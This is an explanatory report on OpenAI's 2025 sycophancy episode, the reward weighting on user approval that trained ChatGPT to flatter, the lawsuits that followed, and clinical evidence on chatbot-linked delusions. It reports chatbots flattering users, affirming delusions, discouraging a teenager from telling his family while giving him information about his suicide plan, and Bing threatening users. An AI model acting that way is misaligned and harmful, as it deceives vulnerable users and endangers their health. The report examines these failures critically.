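Complaints began at once. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

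The previous version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman had admitted on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions. The company told users that they were back on a model "with more balanced responses", which was true only in comparison with HH. After OpenAI withdrew HH within days, hundreds of millions of people continued to use GG.

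Micky Small, a screenwriter, had been using ChatGPT to outline scripts when her conversations with it changed that spring. Bond (2026) reported for NPR in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* that she spent two months caught up in them. HH was available for far less time, so it cannot alone explain a case like hers.

OpenAI and the Times differ on how clear the internal warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although some disliked the change in tone and thought the model "felt" slightly off. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts may be right if the team discussed the problem but never recorded it as a formal test result. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, but its release process included no test to measure it. Its competitor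 Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI's leaders therefore had to choose between good figures and the judgment of a few specialists, and they chose the figures, which the company later said was "the wrong call".

### Why the training rewarded flattery

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model generates several responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, so the result depends on both what the signals measure and how much weight each one gets.

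The April update added a signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a response. People tend to click thumbs-up on answers that agree with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal subtracts two points from a flattering answer and user feedback adds three. If the main signal makes up 80 percent of the score and feedback 20 percent, flattery lowers the score by one point. If each makes up half, flattery raises the score by half a point, and training will produce more flattery even though neither signal has changed.

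The Times explained the cause in one sentence, saying that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly cited too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI was less certain in its fuller account a few days later. Its early assessment was that several changes, including some to memory and to the use of fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but together may have weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

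This also explains why the A/B test missed the problem. It measured whether users liked HH and returned to it, and training had already pushed HH toward whatever users liked. Good results were therefore almost guaranteed, and were very weak evidence that the model was good for anyone. The safety tests also missed the problem because they focused on malicious users trying to get dangerous material out of the model.

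Some summaries of the article went further than its evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says that OpenAI optimized the chatbot specifically to boost interaction rates. The reporters established that return rates helped HH win the trial, and OpenAI confirms that it looks at usage patterns in such trials. The company chose HH despite a warning about how it behaved. But the training signal that both accounts blame was approval of individual answers, and neither shows that OpenAI trained the model directly to make people come back.

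### Warnings from Replika onward

OpenAI employees had worried about emotional dependence on chatbots since 2020, two years before ChatGPT. At that time, outside developers could build products on the company's language model, and one such product was Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings, according to Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI.

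Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked the underlying model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and others considered Replika's use of the technology too risky, but some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

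She tested an older model, so she could not have predicted HH in particular, but she foresaw that vulnerable people would confide in a system nobody had trained to help them, and that training a chatbot to keep people coming back would make this more dangerous. The company discussed the issue again in 2023, after Microsoft's Bing search engine, which used OpenAI's technology, threatened users and told a Times columnist that it loved him.

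OpenAI first studied its users' emotional well-being after it demonstrated a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT in May 2024. Outside testers had begun to thank the chatbot more often and had told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended. That fall, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 users. They also recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day in a monthlong study.

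The researchers had expected the voice to matter, but it made no difference. On average, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were those who used ChatGPT the most. Their conversations had more emotional content and sometimes included pet names or discussions of whether the AI was conscious. Heavy use may harm people, or people who are already lonely or unwell may use the chatbot more. Participants chose how much to talk to it, so the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

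The findings went online in March 2025, the same month the strange emails reached Altman. The safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT remind people to take a break during very long sessions, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some people at the company thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI didn't act on the idea for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. The doubts about the study were reasonable, but OpenAI didn't need strong evidence to try a break reminder, which is easy to add and remove.

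### GPT-5 and the "Code Orange"

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusional ideas more. An October update was meant to help GPT-5 recognize distress and calm conversations. The company also added break reminders and began searching chats for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Parents could get an alert if their child indicated a plan to self-harm.

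Outside researchers agreed that GPT-5 was safer. In October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the person's symptoms instead of only recommending a crisis hotline. But it couldn't detect harmful patterns that developed over many messages. The MIT lab also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises, though it still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly.

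The weakness in long conversations was serious because the people in the most trouble were often those who talked to ChatGPT for hours every day. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company had made "meaningful improvements" in how ChatGPT handled these conversations. OpenAI announced more in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). A separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later chats if a serious risk arises. OpenAI says that, on its own difficult test cases, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so these figures do not show how often ChatGPT still fails.

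Many users found GPT-5 cold when it arrived and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. In mid-October 2025, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some limits. Customers could choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky", and Altman planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, which would reverse the ban from the Replika period.

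That month Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, four people with access to the company's Slack told the Times. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

The memo is strong evidence of what OpenAI wanted after the sycophancy episode, since users' daily return was one of the measures on which HH had done better. It does not show that anyone weakened a safeguard to reach the goal. A company can also attract users with a faster or more capable product, and by then OpenAI had promised to block any release that behaved badly, even if it did well in A/B tests.

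### OpenAI's defense and the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI says its aim is "healthy engagement". Wong told the Times that the company wants to help users "thrive and reach their goals", and that it pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. But someone who can't stop talking to a chatbot also returns every day, so OpenAI can't tell satisfied users from dependent ones by return rate alone. It would have to measure how users are doing, as it had attempted with MIT.

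The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a California teenager who signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. In March 2025 he began talking to it about suicide. It sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and, near the end, gave him practical information about his plan. He died on April 11, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, the update it later withdrew, so the failure was in an earlier version of ChatGPT.

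His parents sued in August 2025. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In a court filing that November responding to the suit, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had misused the product in violation of its terms, which forbid users to bypass its safety measures, and that he had been at risk before he used it. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

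The last argument is weaker than the number makes it seem, because a chatbot that recommends help a hundred times and continues the conversation each time has detected the danger without acting on it. His earlier difficulties are more relevant to the legal question of causation, and a court will have to weigh them against everything ChatGPT wrote to him.

When the article appeared, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, and the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while using ChatGPT. A California court has since combined some of the mental health cases into one proceeding. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks the public to reserve judgment because early filings often leave out important circumstances. The company also promised to let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it can notify if the user seems to need support.

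### New lawsuits and the review of dangerous chats

More private suits followed in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's allegation that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that families have also appeared in court there, where judges must decide whether existing law can hold an AI developer responsible.

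State governments also took legal action against OpenAI. In June, Florida sued the company and Altman, and several states subpoenaed it about user safety while it prepared to sell stock to the public, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits. The attorneys general had coordinated, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints.

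The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The government's case against Google over Safari was also based on what the company had told its customers. Such a claim may be easier to prove than the Raines', because it does not require showing that the chatbot caused a particular death.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". That same month, Common Sense Media reported that safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as promised, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. Chakarian (2026) covered a similar failure for the Los Angeles Times in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. If the alerts don't reach parents, one of the main changes OpenAI made after Adam Raine's death is not working.

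OpenAI now looks for dangerous conversations, which it wasn't doing in early 2025, but it still has to decide what to do when it finds one. In February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that left eight people dead and 25 injured. An automated system at OpenAI had flagged the shooter's chats months earlier. Christian (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote that employees urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but the leaders decided against it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's policy for alerting the police required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the attack.

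A lower threshold might have led to a warning in that case, but it would also pass more private conversations to the police, including those of people who would never have hurt anyone. Valentino-DeVries had already reported on what can happen when police read too much into a technology company's data. Any threshold also depends on staff reading the flagged chats in time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of messages and cannot keep up.

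## How many users are harmed: case counts and clinicians' reports

In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. In one of the article's examples, ChatGPT assured a young mother in Maine that she could contact spirits from another dimension. In another, it told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet and advised him to warn national security agencies.

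Hamilton Morrin, a researcher at King's College London, and his colleagues found three recurring themes in such cases, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. People believe that they have had a revelation about the nature of reality, that the AI is conscious or divine, or that they have a romantic or other close bond with it. All three themes are much older than chatbots, and people have long had delusions about new technology, such as believing that radios were listening to them. But unlike a radio, a chatbot can answer, agree with a delusion and add to it. Many similar cases are harder to explain away than one, as with the "I can't breathe" deaths that Valentino-DeVries counted in 2020.

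The count of nearly 50 crises during ChatGPT use is a minimum and cannot be turned into a rate, because reporters learn of a case only when somebody tells them. Some distressed users wrote to Hill because ChatGPT had suggested it. Deaths and hospital stays are also more likely to reach a newspaper than milder episodes, so three deaths in about 50 cases is not a death rate. An unknown share of the crises might have happened anyway, since some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had a breakdown that year whatever software they used.

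### What clinicians told the Times

The two reporters' second article, "How Bad Are A.I. Delusions? We Asked People Treating Them," published on January 26, 2026, draws on the experience of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. More than 30 of them described dangerous emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts, according to *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots*, a news digest for psychiatrists. By then the Times's own count of cases had passed 50.

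Clinicians can tell a delusion from an odd opinion, and they often know what a patient was like before. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) describes a forensic psychiatrist at UC Davis Health in Sacramento who evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in 2025. She found that chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes. Both had developed messianic beliefs, and in one case the chatbot had expanded on the defendant's psychotic ideas. Two in 30 is about 7 percent, but a forensic psychiatrist mostly sees defendants whose mental state is already in question, so the figure does not apply to defendants in general or to chatbot users.

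A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. Some had no history of mental illness. Their delusions included beliefs that a love interest was sending them secret spiritual messages and that dead relatives were reaching them through digital signals. The psychologist is probably Julia Sheffield, a Vanderbilt specialist in delusional disorders who discussed her Times interview in the Shrinks Rap podcast episode *Can AI Bots Cause Delusions?*. Sheffield co-wrote an October 2026 study of Vanderbilt patient records, so her seven patients may be among the 28 in that study.

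The clinicians also said chatbots had helped patients understand their diagnoses and practice skills, and had given them a nonjudgmental sounding board. But some saw patients' chatbot use as an addiction, and one called it a patient's "meth". Others worried about conversations that had left patients more isolated or anxious.

These clinicians were willing to talk to a newspaper about AI, and nothing suggests that the reporters chose them at random. Therapists whose patients never mention chatbots would have had little reason to take part, so the responses don't show that nearly a third of American therapists have seen a chatbot emergency. Valentino-DeVries does not appear to have published another article on chatbots by early December 2026.

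### OpenAI's estimate of 0.07 percent

OpenAI, which can look across all its users, estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people, the figure the Times printed. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share shows signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one of these groups.

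The 560,000 figure counts users whose messages OpenAI's system flagged for signs of illness, not people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Many of them may not be ill, since the system cannot diagnose anyone. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the system wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 2,000, it would produce about 400,000 false alarms a week, most of the 560,000. OpenAI gives no error rate and warns that its estimates may change materially. The system must also miss some people, such as a user whose delusion reads like an ordinary conversation about physics.

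The estimate also doesn't account for ChatGPT's effect on the user. Someone who was already manic when he opened ChatGPT counts toward the 0.07 percent even if it calms him down and persuades him to see a doctor.

In other respects the figure may be too low. It covers a single week (though Becker's Behavioral Health gives it as a monthly rate), and the total over a year would be higher. OpenAI also did the analysis after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, so the figure doesn't cover the spring of 2025, when GPT-4o, the more flattering model, was in general use.

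To estimate from this figure how many people were harmed, researchers would need to know what percentage of people of the same ages and in the same countries show such signs in a week without using a chatbot. If it were 0.05 percent, the excess among ChatGPT users would be 0.02 percent of users, or 160,000 people. If it were 0.07 percent, there would be no excess. Ordinary figures for psychotic illness can't be used for this comparison, because they count diagnoses or symptoms, not signs in a week's messages. Even a clear excess might mean only that people who are becoming ill are drawn to chatbots.

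Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk. They pointed to studies suggesting that 5 to 15 percent of people are prone to delusional thinking, which would be 40 million to 120 million of ChatGPT's weekly users if those users are typical. Being prone to delusions is not an illness, so this range does not correct OpenAI's number. But it makes Altman's description of the people at risk, "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states", look too narrow, because many people may be vulnerable even if few of them get into trouble in any one week.

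### Is "AI psychosis" psychosis?

Psychosis usually means losing touch with reality, and its symptoms include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking. In the chatbot cases, people report delusions far more often than the other two symptoms, according to Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, which cites the January Times report. They use "AI psychosis" as a provisional term because it is not a diagnosis and does not match any existing one. One of their examples is evidently the Toronto recruiter, who had no previous psychiatric diagnosis. He began by using ChatGPT for his son's schoolwork, and over three weeks he became fixated, paranoid and unable to sleep or eat properly.

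Some of the people involved were psychotic by any definition, though the objection to the name is sound. The Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), identified 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Seven had schizophrenia and another seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features. Because the researchers excluded everyone without a diagnosed psychotic disorder, the study cannot show how often a chatbot-related delusion amounts to psychosis. Doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, use the term "AI-associated psychosis", according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. That term has the advantage of not asserting a cause.

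### New illness or old illness made worse

Skeptics can also argue that chatbots only aggravate existing illness, and the Vanderbilt data partly supports them. Bergson and colleagues searched for AI-related words in the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They then read the notes by hand and sorted the 28 cases by the chatbot's role. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas in 18 cases, become the subject of the delusion in six, and set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

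But 17 of the 28 (61 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 percent of the patients with psychotic disorders who had used AI harmlessly, for example to look up recipes. Of the 28, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so for many of them the existing illness was something other than psychosis, or a psychosis that was only beginning. Doctors may also search harder for a trigger in a first episode, and so be more likely to record that the patient had been using a chatbot.

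Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. This fits the idea that the model's flattery harmed users, but ChatGPT's user base was also growing quickly, so cases would have become more common with any model.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) traces one case message by message. The patient was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), who took a stimulant and had never been psychotic. After losing a lot of sleep while on call, she asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT told her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. When she pressed it, it listed his "digital footprints" and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging.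 Later it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something," and within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital.

The chat logs show that the idea was hers and that ChatGPT, after some resistance, encouraged it. We can't tell from them how much of the effect came from the chatbot and how much from the stimulant and lost sleep. She recovered on antipsychotic medication but relapsed three months later, after stopping it, restarting the stimulant, sleeping little because of air travel and resuming long conversations with ChatGPT. By then ChatGPT was running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", so a less flattering model did not prevent the relapse. The January Times article seems to include the same woman, because Becker's Behavioral Health lists a health professional on ADHD medication who believed her dead brother was communicating with her. Adding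 up published cases could therefore count her more than once.

Sometimes the chatbot clearly did not start the illness. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose mania came from drugs. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. This is still harmful, because a manic patient who stops trusting his doctors may stay ill for longer. Chatbots can therefore be blamed for some of the harm to users who were already ill, but not for all of it.

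Experiments give firmer evidence about how chatbots respond. In a JAMA Psychiatry study of March 2026, Shen and colleagues compared ChatGPT's replies to 79 statements that a person with psychosis might plausibly make and 79 ordinary ones. Every version they tested had a high rate of inappropriate responses, and the free version was the most likely to affirm unstable thinking, The Washington Times (2026) reported. OpenAI says its models have improved, and that clinicians who rated answers in difficult mental health conversations found 39 percent fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But clinicians in OpenAI's reviews agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so what counts as a bad answer is partly a matter of judgment.

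Neither test measured how such replies affect patients. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, concludes that the published cases suggest possible mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That is a fair standard of proof, but the evidence that chatbots worsen psychosis is considerably stronger than the evidence that they cause it in healthy people. OpenAI could use the A/B tests it already runs to check whether signs of psychosis become more common with one version than another. If it assigned versions at random, a clear difference would point to the model rather than the kind of people who use it.

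### The patients clinicians see

All the clinical evidence comes from people who were already in treatment or became ill enough to need it. This inflates any estimated rate of harm, because patients are more vulnerable than the average user, but it also leads to an undercount of total cases, because many people in trouble never see a professional.

The hospital studies found few cases. The 28 Vanderbilt patients were 0.013 percent of everyone who had received mental health care there. In Denmark, researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Olisaeloka and colleagues put the number with documented harm, mostly worsened delusions, at 38, or about 0.07 percent. The match with OpenAI's 0.07 percent is a coincidence, since the Danish figure is the share of patients whose doctors noted possible harm, while OpenAI's is the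 share of users whose messages triggered a detector in a single week. Bergson and colleagues wrote that their own rate "converges" with OpenAI's figures, but that comparison has the same flaw.

Records also contain only what a clinician asked about and wrote down. Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026) reported that Shaddy Saba of New York University and others are urging mental health professionals to ask about AI, as they already do about sleep and alcohol. If many clinicians do not ask, both hospital rates are too low.

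The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* describes the best wider survey of clinicians, from April 2026. The association invited a random sample of licensed psychologists, which avoids one weakness of the Times's group, and 1,242 completed the survey. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 15 percent reported patients who were developing distorted thinking or delusions, and 36 percent reported some dependency. More of the same group reported benefits, with 68 percent saying patients felt supported or validated and 41 percent saying patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy ways of coping. However, feeling validated may not always be a benefit, because chatbots are suspected of harming users by validating them too much.

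The 15 percent is a share of psychologists, not of patients. If every psychologist had 20 patients who used chatbots, and those who reported delusions had each seen one case, fewer than 1 percent of these patients would be affected. In the same survey, 97 percent of psychologists thought chatbots may reinforce negative behavior or delusional beliefs, but that figure measures their concern rather than cases they have seen.

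Only 6.3 percent of the psychologists completed the survey, and those with a striking case may have been more likely to respond. Inviting people at random would not correct for that. The association says it invited more than 22,000 people, while epocrates, a medical information service, gives a figure of more than 19,700, which fits the response rate better. Still, 15 percent of even this group is far more than a handful of psychologists, so it is hard to argue that the Times had collected only a few freak cases.

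Clinicians' reports don't cover people who are not in therapy. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* cites a George Mason University survey in which 54 percent of people had used AI to manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs, and 15 percent did so every day. A clinician hears about those conversations only if the person becomes a patient and mentions them.
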